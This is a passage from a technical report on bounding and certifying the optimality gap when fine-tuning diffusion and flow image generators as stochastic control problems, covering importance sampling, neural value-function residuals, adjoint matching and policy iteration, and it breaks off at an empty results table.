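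More samples reduce the bias, but the number required can be enormous. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that roughly exp(KL(P* ‖ P^base)) samples are necessary and sufficient when the log weights vary little under P*. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, give the exact condition that the sample size n must be large compared with the ratio of the target density to the sampling density at a typical draw from the target.

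In the Brownian example with a = 5, the divergence is 12.5, which suggests that about 270,000 runs are needed. With 1,000 runs, about half of the estimates fall below 9.7, while the true V is 12.5.

If the rewards span a range R, the divergence is at most R/α. In the worst case, R/α = 10 therefore requires 22,000 runs, and R/α = 100 requires 10⁴³. But if a detector passes 1% of base outputs, a few hundred runs give a rough estimate however small α is. *Importance sampling for Bayesian inference* (2026) points out that the sample size grows exponentially with the dimension if the divergence grows in proportion to it, so high dimension can push a problem towards the worst case. The paper avoids this growth by averaging the error over random observations, but that doesn't help a developer who needs a bound for one particular prompt.

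Worse, a developer may be unable to tell from the samples that anything is missing. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the usual check, the sample variance of the weights, can indicate convergence far too early. They propose checking the largest weight's share of the total instead, but concede that this can fail too. To adapt their counterexample to generators, suppose one base output in a million is of a special type with reward 13.8α, and all others have reward 0. The special outputs have weight exp(13.8), about a million, so the average weight is about 2, V is about 0.69α, and half of the optimal model's outputs are of the special type. But 99% of the time, 10,000 base runs contain no special outputs. Every weight is then 1, so both checks pass and the estimate of V is 0. Since the base model has J = 0, the developer would wrongly conclude that it is already optimal.

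Sampling from the trained controller often works better. Since exp(S/α) has mean exp(V/α) under P^u, we can estimate V by averaging exp(S/α) over controlled runs, and the relevant divergence becomes KL(P* ‖ P^u). With a = 5 and a constant push of 4, J is 12 and S is 12 + B₁, so a thousand controlled runs estimate V = 12.5 to within about 0.04. This estimate is still too low on average, and it can still miss the decisive outputs. If the controller produces them with probability q, n runs miss them all with probability (1 − q)ⁿ.

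### Bounds from both sides

Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, trap the logarithm of a normalising constant between two sampled bounds. Here the constant is Z = exp(V/α), and J(u)/α is already a lower bound on its logarithm. An upper bound on V comes from averaging over optimal paths instead of the controller's:

E_{P*}[ r(X_T) − α log(dP^u/dP^base) ] = V(0, x₀) + α KL(P* ‖ P^u).

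With a = 1 and u = 0.8 this equals 0.52, so V lies between 0.48 and 0.52.

Researchers who train diffusion models to sample from a known density use the same two bounds, which they call the ELBO and EUBO (evidence lower and upper bound). *From discrete-time policies to continuous-time diffusion samplers* (2025) writes the lower bound as log Z minus the path divergence, which is the gap identity divided by α. According to *On scalable and efficient training of diffusion samplers* (2025), the upper bound reveals mode collapse, where a sampler covers only some clusters of the target, while the lower bound may not. The upper bound also reveals the problem in the special-type example, where using the base model as the controller gives a lower bound on V of 0 and an upper bound of 6.9α.

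Two papers on molecular simulation bound the free-energy difference between two states, which is essentially a difference of log Z. *Nonadiabatic force matching for alchemical free-energy estimation* (2025) derives one bound from a forward process and one from a backward process. *FEAT* (2025) tightens such bounds by averaging several exponentiated path weights before taking the logarithm.

The upper bound is hard to use because it requires samples from the target. Grosse and colleagues get an exact sample by simulating the data from the model. In fine-tuning, a developer can obtain exact optimal paths by running the rejection sampler of the previous section from x₀. Drawing the paths from a well-trained controller takes less compute but voids the guarantee, since the controller may fail to produce the outputs that the bound is meant to expose.

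Rejection sampling also gives V directly, because the probability A of keeping a path satisfies

V(0, x₀) = r_max + α log A.

The number of kept paths follows a binomial distribution, so a standard confidence interval for A can be converted into one for V. The interval is valid at any sample size and for any reward with a known maximum. For the detector with a 1% pass rate and α = 0.1, 10,000 runs yield about 100 kept paths, and the 95% interval for V is 0.52 to 0.56. If no paths are kept, A is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so V ≤ r_max − α log(n/3). In the special-type example, 10,000 runs with none kept give V ≤ 5.7α. This is far above the true value of 0.69α, but it is a valid bound, whereas the plain estimate was 0. Each tenfold increase in n lowers the bound by only 2.3α, which helps little when α is small compared with the range of rewards. Chertkov has the same problem. A finite-sample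 confidence bound exists for the grid problem but is vacuous at the small values of λ that occur in practice, so the percentages for the test grid rest on Monte Carlo estimates that err on the unsafe side.

Annealing, which passes through a series of intermediate distributions, can need far fewer samples. Guo, Tao and Chen (2025) prove in *Complexity Analysis of Normalizing Constant Estimation* that the work needed to estimate Z within relative error ε grows as dβ²𝒜²/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the dimension, β measures the smoothness of the target's log-density, and 𝒜 measures the effort of moving along the chosen route between distributions. A relative error of ε in Z produces an error of about αε in V. The explicit dependence on dimension is only linear, but 𝒜 can be large for the usual route when the target has several separate clusters, as image distributions presumably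 do.

Finite step sizes can also invalidate a bound. *One-Step Diffusion Samplers via Self-Distillation and Deterministic Flow* (2025) shows that a lower bound built from the exact density ratio of the discrete steps holds for any step size, but that one common discretisation of the continuous formula does not guarantee a lower bound. Fine-tuning with a fixed σ avoids the problem because both samplers take Gaussian steps of equal variance, and the discretised S contains their exact density ratio. The bound then applies to the log-average for the finite loop, not for the continuous process.

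When the starting noise is random, the target is the average of V(0, X_0), and estimating it directly takes many runs from each of many starting points. Pooling all the runs into a single log-average also gives a valid upper bound, but it is looser unless the sampler is memoryless. In the example where a share ρ of the output variance comes from the starting noise, pooling overstates the average by a²ρ/2.

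### What a small gap allows

Suppose a certificate shows that KL(P^u ‖ P*) ≤ 0.02, and some kind of output has probability p under the optimal model. Its probability q under the controller must satisfy

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ 0.02,

because the divergence between the yes/no outcomes cannot exceed the divergence between the paths. For p equal to one in a million, q can be as large as 0.29%, about 2,900 times p.

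Some controller attains this limit. Its path distribution is the optimal one with the probability of paths that end in the rare event raised to 0.29% and the rest scaled down. In the Brownian example with a = 1, its objective is 0.48, the same as for the constant push of 0.8, so nobody could tell the two controllers apart from J and V alone. The constant push does far less harm, raising the probability of outputs below −3.75 only from one in a million under the optimum to 2.6 in a million.

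With a divergence of 0.02, the controller could also completely omit a group of outputs that makes up 2% of the optimal distribution.

The divergence is the gap divided by α, so the same gap allows a larger divergence when the penalty weight is small. At α = 0.01, a gap of 0.02 allows a divergence of 2, and the one-in-a-million event could then happen 18% of the time. Guaranteeing that its probability is at most ten in a million would require a certified gap below 0.000014α, and both W and the simulated J would have to be at least that accurate.

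Even then, the guarantee would be relative to the event's probability under the optimal model, which is usually unknown. Knowing the event's probability under the base model gives only the loose exp(R/α) limit from the previous section. For a specific forbidden output, it makes more sense to bound the probability directly, as barrier certificates do.

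## When a neural network stands in for the value function

In high dimensions the natural candidate for a bounding function W is a neural network, whose gradient also supplies a controller. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, so it is plausible that some network comes close to V. This does not show that the network a developer has just trained comes close. *Numerical analysis of physics-informed neural networks and related models* (De Ryck and Mishra, 2024) reviews what can go wrong: the network may be too small, the training points may be too few, or the optimiser may stop early. A less familiar danger is that a network can nearly satisfy the HJB equation and still be far from its solution. Whether this can happen depends on the equation and on how one measures "nearly", so longer training cannot rule it out.

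### Stability

A physics-informed neural network, or PINN, is a network W trained to make its residual R small at randomly drawn times and states, together with the mismatch W(T, x) − r(x) at the end. The usual loss is the average of R². More generally, write n for the number of coordinates of x and

‖R‖_p = ( ∫₀ᵀ ∫ |R(t, x)|^p dx dt )^{1/p}.

As p grows, the largest values of |R| count for more, and in the limit only the maximum matters.

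Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is L² Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?*, call an equation stable for a given choice of norms if the error in W is at most a constant times the sum of the residual and the final mismatch, whenever those two are small. They measure the error in the value and in its slope together, because the control is σ∇W/α. A small error in the value alone does not guarantee a good control. In the Brownian example with a = 1, let W = V + 0.01 sin(100x). W stays within 0.01 of V, but the control swings between 0 and 2 instead of staying at 1, and the controller loses about half of the optimal objective value of 0.5.

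A function W with residual R is the exact value function of a slightly different problem, in which the sampler receives a reward of −R(t, X_t) per unit of time and W(T, X_T) at the end. *Convergence of kernel and neural-network methods* (Nakano, 2026) uses this interpretation for problems with bounded coefficients and controls. If |R| is at most η everywhere and W(T, ·) is within η′ of the true terminal reward, the total reward under any control differs between the two problems by at most Tη + η′. The error in W therefore has the same bound, which does not depend on the dimension. If the bound on R holds only inside a large box, the error bound has an extra term for paths that leave the box.

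### What an average residual can hide

Average errors are less reliable than the maximum error. For the quadratic penalty of fine-tuning, Theorem 4.3 of Wang and colleagues gives stability when the norm's exponent p is at least 2 and at least n/2. The theorem also requires measuring the final mismatch in a norm with exponent above n²/2, although a developer can avoid that condition by building the network so that W(T, x) = r(x) exactly. With n = 10,000 coordinates, p must be at least 5,000, which in practice means measuring the maximum error.

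Theorem 4.4, the negative result, shows that for some equation in the class studied and any p up to n/4, a smooth function can have the correct final values and an arbitrarily small residual in the p-norm, but an arbitrarily large error.

The appendix shows that the equation in question is

∂ₜu − Δu + |∇u|² = 0.

Reversing time and changing the sign of u turns this into the HJB equation for fine-tuning a Brownian base model with σ = √2 and α = 1. So the bad case is one of the simplest fine-tuning problems, posed in many dimensions.

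The published proof seems to contain an error. Lemma D.1 treats second derivatives as more integrable than its assumptions allow when p exceeds n, which is the case the proof uses. The functions the proof constructs in fact stay close to the true solution, because their residual is a small multiple of |x|^−0.7 and a diffusing particle accumulates only a small total of it on average. The theorem is still true, and the hidden-reward reading gives a simpler example that works for every p below n/2.

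A candidate value function can have a small residual norm ‖R‖₂ and still have a large error at a point. For example, a Brownian base model with n = 10, σ = α = T = 1 and zero reward has the value function V = 0. Suppose the candidate W is the value function of the same problem with an added reward of 30/δ² per unit of time, paid only inside a ball of radius δ around the origin. (Smoothing the reward at the edge of the ball makes W smooth.) In the original problem, the residual of W is −30/δ² in the ball and zero outside. At δ = 0.1 the residual in the ball is −3,000, but the ball's volume is so small that ‖R‖₂ is only 0.05. By the Cole–Hopf formula, W(0, 0) is at least 3,000 plus the logarithm of the probability that Brownian motion stays in the ball for the whole run. That logarithm is at least −2,879, so W(0, 0) is at least 121, while the true value is 0. Reducing the radius tenfold divides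 ‖R‖₂ by a thousand and multiplies the lower bound on the error by a hundred.

The controller derived from this W steers toward the ball and uses a lot of control effort to stay there against the noise, for no actual reward. Since R is never positive, W still passes the supersolution test, and 121 is a valid but useless upper bound on V. A hidden penalty in a small ball would do much less damage, because a path starting elsewhere can nearly always miss the ball.

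According to these results, the squared residual that most PINNs use is safe for n ≤ 4 but can fail for n ≥ 5.

### What happened in 100 and 250 dimensions

Wang and colleagues also trained networks on a problem whose solution they could compute. In this report's notation, the base model is Brownian with σ = √2, α = T = 1, and the reward is −log((1 + |x|²)/2). The networks had four layers of 4,096 units. One training method minimised the average squared residual. The other approximated training on the worst case by moving each batch of training points 20 steps towards larger squared residuals before updating the network on them. The errors below are relative to the average size of the true solution, or of the solution and its slopes together.

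| Training | Value, n = 100 | Value and slope, n = 100 | Value, n = 250 | Value and slope, n = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average residual | 3.47% | 11.31% | 6.74% | 17.51% |
| Worst-case residual | 0.27% | 2.22% | 0.95% | 4.38% |

Worst-case training is clearly better here. But an error of 3.47% is modest given that the theorem allows errors of any size, and the average loss fell only to 0.041, which is not close to zero. The table contains no evidence that ordinary training finds hidden spikes.

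The choice of test points may explain part of the improvement. The training points were drawn from a standard Gaussian, so in 100 dimensions their length was about 10. The test points were drawn uniformly from the unit cube, where the typical length is 5.8. A Gaussian draw almost never lands that close to the origin. The uphill search could move every coordinate by up to 1, so it may have helped partly by spreading the training points over more of the space.

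Minimising ‖R‖_p directly with a larger p did not work. The value error at n = 100 was 2.42% for p = 4, 53.55% for p = 8 and 113.24% for p = 16. Wang and colleagues explain that at high p most sampled points contribute almost nothing to the loss, so estimates of the loss are very noisy. The stability theorem implies that a network with a small loss of this kind would be accurate, but it does not guarantee that training on sampled points can find one.

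### A linear equation, weighted by the base model

Mou (2025), in *Is RL fine-tuning harder than regression?*, reaches a much more favourable conclusion about the same kind of problem. Mou's control a is the whole change to the drift, a = σu, so the maximisation in the HJB equation is

max over a of { a·∇V − (α/2σ²)|a|² } = (σ²/2α)|∇V|², attained at a = σ²∇V/α.

The paper prints the coefficient as α/2 instead of 1/(2α). Only the correct coefficient lets the substitution h = exp(V/α) cancel the quadratic term, and the paper goes on to use the linear equation that results. (It also misprints the running-reward term, but a constant running reward has no effect on the control.)

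Linearity changes the stability question completely. Suppose a network g approximates h and matches exp(r/α) at time T. Let e = g − h be its error, and let ρ = ∂ₜg + b·∇g + (σ²/2)Δg be its residual in the linear equation. Itô's formula applied to e² along runs of the base model gives

E[e(0, X_0)²] + ∫₀ᵀ σ² E|∇e|² dt = −2 ∫₀ᵀ E[eρ] dt.

The error e(t, x) is minus the average of ∫ₜᵀ ρ ds over base-model runs that start from x at time t. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E[e(t, X_t)²] is then at most T∫E[ρ²] dt, and the slope term above is at most √2·T∫E[ρ²] dt. So a small average squared residual implies a small error in both value and slope, in any dimension, provided the averages are over the states the base model visits.

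Mou builds a learning method on the same identity. The data are independent runs of the base model, observed at random times, with their rewards. The method picks a function f̂ from a class F by making the residual nearly uncorrelated with the available changes to f̂, instead of making the residual itself small. The main theorem is an oracle inequality, so called because it compares f̂ with the choice of an oracle who knows h:

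‖f̂ − h‖ ≤ C · min over f in F of ‖f − h‖′ + statistical error.

The norm on the left combines the squared value and the squared slope, averaged over the base model's states at all times, with extra terms for the start and the end. The norm on the right also includes the time derivative. The statistical error shrinks as the number of runs grows, and can shrink faster than in ordinary regression if the class nearly contains h, because the base dynamics are known and the effective noise is proportional to the approximation error. Mou shows that the optimality gap of the resulting controller goes to zero at nearly the same rate as the error on the left.

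This is consistent with the failure of PINNs because the two results measure the residual differently. Taking logarithms compresses a huge error in h into a moderate one in V, and the p-norm weights every region of space by its volume, whether or not the sampler goes there. In the example with the ball, the linear residual is ρ = gR/α, and g is at least e¹²¹ at the centre at time 0. The base-weighted average of ρ² is therefore extremely large, which shows that W is a poor solution. Mou also assumes bounded rewards and a bounded function class, which exclude such a W.

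Computing the control from h brings back part of the difficulty, because the formula, σ∇g/g, divides by g. Where g is small, a small absolute error in g is a large relative error. For a pass/fail detector at α = 0.1, h ranges from 1 to 22,026. Where the base model never passes, h = 1 and V = 0. An error of +1 in g, less than a twenty-thousandth of the range, raises the estimate of V from 0 to 0.07. Mou's constants depend on α and could be very large when α is small.

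Rare outputs also remain a problem. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million output type with a high reward, a network with g = 1 everywhere misses that type. The exact base-weighted error is enormous, but 10,000 sampled runs would almost always show no error.

Mou's other assumptions exclude much of current practice. The noise must stay between two positive constants, which rules out samplers without noise and the memoryless schedule, whose noise is infinite at the start and zero at the end. The class F must be convex, meaning it contains the average of any two of its members. Networks of a fixed architecture do not form a convex class, and Mou leaves them to future work. Nobody knows how close the best member of F is to h for a real reward, so the inequality supports the method but does not give a numerical bound for any particular trained model.

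Freezing the control also makes the equation linear. Policy iteration does this in every round, and *Physics-informed approach for exploratory Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations via policy iterations* (2025) bounds the average squared error of a network trained this way. The bound has separate parts for the error from solving each linear equation, updating the policy, and stopping after finitely many rounds.

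### Errors in the control itself

Most fine-tuning skips V and trains the control directly. Bokanowski, Chassagneux and colleagues (2026), in *Neural feedback approximation for stochastic control with degenerate diffusions*, bound the optimality gap of a network trained like this on a fixed time grid. In outline, their Theorem 4.6 states that

average gap ≤ C · (distance from a near-optimal control to the network class + a term for leaving a large ball) + ε + η.

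Here ε is the gap of the near-optimal control used for comparison, and η is how far training stops short of the best network in the class. The theorem takes η as given. It holds with or without noise, so it measures the distance in the worst case over the ball. A sampler without noise can spend its whole run exactly where two controls differ, as in the earlier example of a point resting on a corner of V.

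The constant C grows very fast with L, the largest slope allowed for the control. With T = 1, σ = 1, a base drift with slope at most 1, and L = 10, the proof bounds the mean squared distance between two controlled paths with a factor of e¹⁵⁵, which contributes more than 10³³ to C after the square root. Bokanowski and colleagues warn of this exponential growth and give no rate at which larger networks reduce the gap. The optimal control in their setting may jump, and approximating a jump more closely requires a larger L.

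With noise and a quadratic penalty, much of the preceding analysis is unnecessary because the optimality gap of a control u is exactly (α/2)E∫|u − u*|² dt, where u* is the optimal control and the expectation is over paths generated by u. If α = T = 1 and u stays within 0.1 of u*, the gap is at most 0.005, however steep either control is. The general theorem has an exponential constant because it also covers samplers without noise.

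If the residual is measured in a badly chosen norm, it can be small while the control error is large, even for linear equations in two or three dimensions. *Residual minimisation for transport-based optimal control* (Pryer and Rekatsinas, 2026) studies a simplified radiotherapy problem in which the control is the radiation entering the body at each point and angle. The natural residual gives little weight to rays that only graze the surface, but the control penalty counts those rays in full. The paper constructs controls whose residual goes to zero while the control error, measured as in the objective, does not. Giving the grazing rays full weight in one term of the residual restores a bound on the optimality gap.

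### Checking the worst case for images

The worst-case residual would settle the matter in any dimension, so one would like to deduce it from the average that training already reports. This is possible if R cannot change too quickly, since a tall spike must then also be wide. Nakano makes the argument precise. If R has Lipschitz constant Λ, its maximum is at most a constant times

‖R‖₂^{2/(n+3)} · Λ^{(n+1)/(n+3)},

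plus a multiple of ‖R‖₂. To make this bound ten times smaller at fixed Λ, one has to reduce ‖R‖₂ by a factor of 100 when n = 1, and by about 3 × 10⁵¹ when n = 100. Nakano's experiments are in one and two dimensions.

Searching for large residuals, as in worst-case training, gives only a lower bound on the maximum. The search follows the slope of R², and in the example with the ball, R is zero outside the ball, so the slope there can't lead the search to it. The maximum may also be much larger than the error it bounds. At the end of the 100-dimensional run, the worst-case loss was still 0.711. A residual of about that size would allow a value error of about 0.7, but the measured error was 0.27%, or roughly 0.01.

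The remaining option is to prove a bound on R over a whole region. Liu does this for noiseless systems, giving sufficient conditions, based on local estimates of second derivatives, that a formal verifier can check. For an image generator, R contains the pretrained drift b and the sum of n second derivatives of W. The engineer would therefore also have to prove bounds on the pretrained network at every state, including states that look nothing like a half-finished image. This looks infeasible for networks of this size. The constant function W = r_max passes only because its derivatives are zero, which removes b from the residual.

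The worst case is more than one needs, however. Suppose W(T, x) = r(x), and let û = σ∇W/α. Applying the residual identity of the previous section once to û and once to the optimal control, and subtracting, gives

V(0, x₀) − J(û) ≤ E_{P*}∫₀ᵀ R dt − E_{P^û}∫₀ᵀ R dt.

The gap depends only on the residual along the optimal paths and the controller's own paths. If |R| ≤ ε on both, the gap is at most 2εT. A constant residual cancels out. In the Brownian example, W = x + 0.55(1 − t) gives R = −0.05 everywhere, and the controller û = 1 is exactly optimal even though W(0, 0) is too high by 0.05.

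A developer can estimate the controller's average by running the controller. This would immediately expose the W with the ball, because the simulated objective would be far below W(0, 0). Estimating the average over optimal paths requires the rejection sampler or something that takes as much computation. Both estimates come from samples, so they can miss a large residual on rare but important paths.

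## What training reaches

Training the control directly produces no candidate value function, so there is no residual to check. Developers then rely on theorems about the training method. The best-known theorem is about adjoint matching, which Domingo-Enrich and colleagues introduced in 2024. If the control u can be any function, the expected training loss has exactly one critical point, the optimal control u*. At a critical point, small changes to the control have no first-order effect on the loss, and gradient descent can stop only at such a point.

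### One round of adjoint matching

Each round starts from the current control u and has three steps:

1. Simulate a batch of paths from noise to output, using the memoryless noise schedule.
2. On each path, compute the gradient of the reward at the output and carry it backwards through the base model's drift: dp̃/dt = −(∇b)ᵀp̃, with p̃(T) = ∇r(X_T).
3. Treat the paths and p̃ as fixed data, and take a gradient step on the regression loss ½∫₀ᵀ |u(t, X_t) − σp̃/α|² dt.

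The vector p̃ is called the lean adjoint. Unlike the equation for the maximum principle's adjoint p, its equation has no unknown term q dB, so a computer can solve it on one path at a time. The solution therefore depends on future noise, but the regression averages over that noise, and the average of p̃ given the path so far is exactly p.

The word "lean" refers to another simplification. Changing the state at time t also changes every later control, because u depends on the state. The exact derivative of the objective therefore contains extra terms of the form (∇u)ᵀ(σp̃ − αu). These terms average to zero at the optimum u*, and the lean adjoint omits them everywhere. This saves the computation needed to differentiate the fine-tuned network with respect to its input. But away from u*, the gradient of the loss is no longer the gradient of J, so a training step may not improve J.

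In the Brownian example with r(x) = ax, p̃ equals a on every path, so one exact regression gives the optimal control. A curved reward takes more rounds. For r(x) = x²/4, with σ = α = T = 1 and a start at 0, the optimal control is x/(1 + t). Here p̃ = X_1/2 along the whole path, so an exact regression sets the new u(t, x) to half the average output that the current control produces from x at time t. If the initial control is u = 0, the coefficient of x at time 0 is 0.5, 0.82, 0.96 and 0.99 after the first four rounds, and it converges to the correct value of 1. The optimality gap is only 0.007 after the first round.

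### Why there is only one critical point

Suppose û is a critical point. The regression is free to change u at any time and state, so û must already equal the average target there:

û(t, x) = σE[p̃(t) | X_t = x]/α.

The terms that the lean adjoint leaves out then average to zero, so restoring them changes nothing. With them restored, the average of p̃ satisfies the same equation as the gradient of J(t, x; û), the expected reward minus penalty under û. That equation has only one solution, so û = σ∇J/α. J(t, x; û) therefore solves the HJB equation, and if the HJB equation has only one solution, û is optimal.

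Domingo-Enrich and colleagues found the lean loss heuristically, then checked that it had the right critical point. Domingo-Enrich and Han derive it from the stochastic maximum principle. They show that gradient descent on the expected loss is a continuous version of a classical algorithm, the method of successive approximations. This algorithm simulates forwards, solves for the adjoint backwards, and picks the best push at each state. It was hard to use for systems with noise because computing q requires second derivatives of the value function, but the lean adjoint removes the need for q.

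Their theorem assumes that the noise depends on time alone, that the HJB equation has a unique solution, that r has a continuous derivative, and that J(t, x; û) is smooth enough for the classical verification theorem. The assumption about r fails for a pass/fail detector, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. This makes p̃ zero on every path, so the base model has a loss of exactly zero even though it is not optimal.

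### From functions to networks

A network can change the control u only in the directions its weights allow, and u can be critical in those directions without being critical in all directions. Domingo-Enrich and Han treat guarantees for classes of controls restricted in this way as outside the scope of their paper.

In an extreme case, the network can output only a constant control u. The reward is r(x) = −(x² − 1)², which has two peaks, with b = 0, T = 1, σ² = α = 0.01 and a start at 0. At u = 0 the outputs are symmetric about 0, so the reward gradients average to zero and the loss has a critical point, where the objective is −0.98. At each of the other two critical points, nearly all outputs go towards a single peak and the objective is −0.46. The true optimum is −0.44, with outputs divided equally between the peaks. The generator can therefore miss half of the desired outputs with an objective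 only 0.02 below the optimum.

Adjoint matching may not even find the best control in a restricted class, because the lean loss and J have different gradients. For r(x) = x²/4 and controls of the form kx with k constant, J is highest at k = 0.597, but the lean loss has its critical point at k = 0.604. The difference is negligible here, but the theorem does not bound it for a network.

The theorem also doesn't apply to a run that stops early, and the loss is a poor guide to how far the control is from optimal. Because p̃ depends on future noise, even the optimal control cannot match it exactly, so the loss stays above zero. In the example with r(x) = x²/4, the loss is 0.125 for the base model and 0.097 at the exact optimum. For an image model the minimum is unknown, so a developer who sees the loss level off cannot tell whether the control is nearly optimal or the optimiser is stuck.

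A unique critical point doesn't guarantee convergence either. If the same example starts from u = 4x, and every round solves its regression exactly, the coefficient at time 0 grows to 27, then 406, then more than a million. Starting from the base model avoids this divergence in the example. Domingo-Enrich and Han point out that successive approximations can diverge even without noise, and suggest limiting the size of each update. They leave a convergence guarantee for adjoint matching to future work. An older regression loss is convex in u, which helps with convergence, but it weights each path by an estimate of its importance. According to Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, the variance of those weights grows exponentially with the dimension, which makes the method impractical for image models.

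### Policy iteration with a convergence rate

Han and colleagues prove that an algorithm called PI-FT (policy iteration for fine-tuning) converges. The result applies to the finite DDPM loop, under the lower bound on the penalty weights that makes the optimal control unique. In the earlier notation, step k of the base model has mean μ_k(x) and variance s_k², and the control shifts the mean by δ, with a penalty set by β_k.

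PI-FT works backwards from the last step, where the value function is the reward. At step k it starts from δ = 0 and repeats

δ_new(x) = (s_k²/β_k) E[ ∇V_{k+1}(μ_k(x) + δ_old(x) + s_k ε) ].

After a set number of repetitions, the algorithm computes V_k from the resulting shift and moves on to step k − 1. If ∇V_{k+1} has Lipschitz constant L, each repetition multiplies the distance between two different shifts by at most s_k²L/β_k. The condition on the weights keeps this factor at or below 1 − λ, for some λ between 0 and 1. Each repetition therefore removes at least a fraction λ of the remaining error, which is linear convergence. The hardest part of the proof is showing that the approximate value functions stay smooth, with Lipschitz constants that do not grow with the number of repetitions.

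Errors at late steps carry over to earlier ones, and the bound multiplies them by at least 1/λ per backward step. With λ = ½ and 50 steps, the total factor can reach 2⁴⁹, or about 6 × 10¹⁴. Each repetition halves the error, so about 49 extra repetitions per step offset this growth. A larger λ speeds up convergence but requires heavier penalty weights, which keep the optimal model closer to the base model.

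The theorem requires that the reward be known and that the algorithm compute every expectation exactly at every x. The proof still holds with an error in ∇V_{k+1} if that error has a known bound at every state, but nobody can establish such a bound for a network trained on images. So developers cannot run the theorem's algorithm at that scale.

Han and colleagues also outline a version with finitely many parameters, in which the control is a matrix K_k times a fixed list of features of x. They assume realizability, meaning that some choice of matrices gives the optimal control u* exactly. If the features are well behaved, the last step's objective is strongly concave in K_k, so it has a single stationary point. With that matrix fixed at its optimum, the same argument applies to the step before, and so on back to the first. Gradient ascent therefore converges to the global optimum if the objective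 is also smooth in the parameters. The linear rate is only a conjecture in this version, supported by a proof sketch. Realizability is the harder assumption to defend, since checking it would require knowing u*.

### Finite steps and a different sampler

Even the exact u* introduces an error when it is run with finitely many steps. In the example with r(x) = x²/4, the output variance should be 2, but ten steps give 1.86 and 40 steps give 1.96, an error of roughly 1.5 times the step size. Errors in averages generally shrink in proportion to the step size when the drift, noise and reward are smooth, but the standard result does not cover the memoryless schedule, whose noise is infinite at the start. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues shift the schedule slightly to avoid dividing by zero, so their base sampler is only approximately memoryless.

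Developers also often turn off the sampler's noise when they deploy the model. This doesn't change the output distribution if memoryless fine-tuning has reached its exact optimum, but it generally does if the control is only partly trained.

The difference is easy to calculate in a one-dimensional flow model. Let the data follow N(0, 1), let the model follow the straight path from noise to data, and let the reward be r(x) = ax with α = 1. The optimal control raises the average output by a, with or without noise. Control applied before time t contributes a share t²/q of this shift with memoryless noise and t/√q without noise, where q = (1 − t)² + t². Suppose training has found the optimal control for the second half of the run but left the first half unchanged. The average output is then 0.5a with noise and 0.29a without. If training has fitted only the first half, the averages are 0.5a and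 0.71a. Measuring the reward with the training sampler may therefore overstate or understate the deployed sampler's reward.

In *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, Sheng, Zhao and colleagues bound the reward gap, which is the difference in average reward between the two samplers. For Gaussian data, reward r(x) = −(x − 1)² and a noising process of length T, the gap is at most about 1/(2T) for a variance-exploding model, which adds noise without shrinking the data, and about e^{−T²/2}/2 for a variance-preserving model, which shrinks the data as it adds noise. Both bounds are about 0.006, the first at T = 80 and the second at T = 3. In both examples, however, fine-tuning adjusts a single number that scales a fixed pattern of pushes, so it cannot fit only one half of the run.

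The paper also has a theorem for general data, which bounds the distance between the two output distributions by a multiple of the noise level. It requires that the network's score be Lipschitz and that the noising process separate any two points quickly enough. Variance-preserving noising pulls points together, and variance-exploding noising leaves the distance between them unchanged. The theorem as stated therefore excludes both standard families of models, including Stable Diffusion v1.5, which the paper uses in its experiments.

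In those experiments, Sheng and colleagues fine-tuned the model with DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning method that treats each denoising step as an action. With ImageReward as the reward and 1.2 times the usual sampling noise, the average score rose from 0.320 to 1.031 when sampling with noise and 0.915 without it. A remark in the paper contradicts its table by saying that the noiseless sampler scored higher. The 0.12 gap is about a sixth of the improvement, and they report that such gaps narrowed as training went on. Their version of DDPO has no KL penalty, so the result that both samplers agree at the optimum does not apply to it.

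### The 2024 image experiment

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tested adjoint matching on a text-to-image flow model that produces 512 × 512 images. They multiplied the ImageReward score by a constant and kept α = 1, so a multiplier of 12,500 has the same effect as α = 0.00008 on the original score. They ran each method three times on random sets of 40,000 training prompts and evaluated each run on 1,000 test prompts. The table gives results for sampling without noise. HPS v2 is a human-preference model that was not used in training. Diversity is the average distance between the features of images made from the same prompt.

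| Method | Multiplier | HPS v2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 17.89 | 56.53 |
| DRaFT-1 | – | 24.37 | 27.39 |
| Discrete adjoint | 12,500 | 19.73 | 53.36 |
| Continuous adjoint | 12,500 | 21.34 | 48.41 |
| Adjoint matching | 1,000 | 23.29 | 43.10 |
| Adjoint matching | 12,500 | 24.49 | 37.24 |

DRaFT-1 follows the reward gradient through only the last sampling step and has no KL penalty. Adjoint matching reached about the same preference score and kept more variety. Neither the preference score nor the variety score measures the optimality gap.

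The table contains indirect evidence about the gap. The two older adjoint methods differentiate the whole simulation. With a multiplier of 12,500, they have the same objective as adjoint matching, and so the same unique optimum. All three methods had roughly the same training time but produced very different results, so at least two of them stopped well short of the optimum.

Adjoint matching probably did too. If one image scores just 0.001 higher than another on ImageReward, the exact optimum with this multiplier raises its relative probability by a factor of e^12.5, or about 270,000, compared with the base model. Such a model would draw almost entirely from the highest-scoring images that the base model can produce. Those images are unlikely to retain two thirds of the base model's diversity, although they could in principle be that varied. If this is right, the model stayed near its base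 in large part because of the training budget, and the tilted distribution is a poor guide to where the run ended.

### Measured gaps

Measuring the gap directly requires a problem whose optimum is known. Domingo-Enrich and Han (2026) use two such problems, both with noise that depends on the state, which the original method does not cover. The process is a controlled geometric Brownian motion, whose noise is proportional to the state.

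When σ depends on x, a small change to the state also changes all the later noise. The adjoint equation then needs an extra noise term and a drift correction, both built from the derivatives of σ. If σ depended on the control as well, training would also need a second adjoint with one entry for every pair of coordinates, or 10⁸ entries for 10,000 coordinates. In the test problems, σ does not depend on the control, so the comparison is between the full first-order adjoint and the lean one, which omits the derivatives of σ.

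The target in the first problem has three equally likely clusters. All runs start from a fixed point, so the optimal outputs follow the target exactly. The cluster error in the table is the total-variation distance between the cluster shares of the controlled outputs and those of direct samples from the target. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Dimension | Gap, full | Gap, lean | Cluster error, full | Cluster error, lean |
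|---|---|---|---|---|
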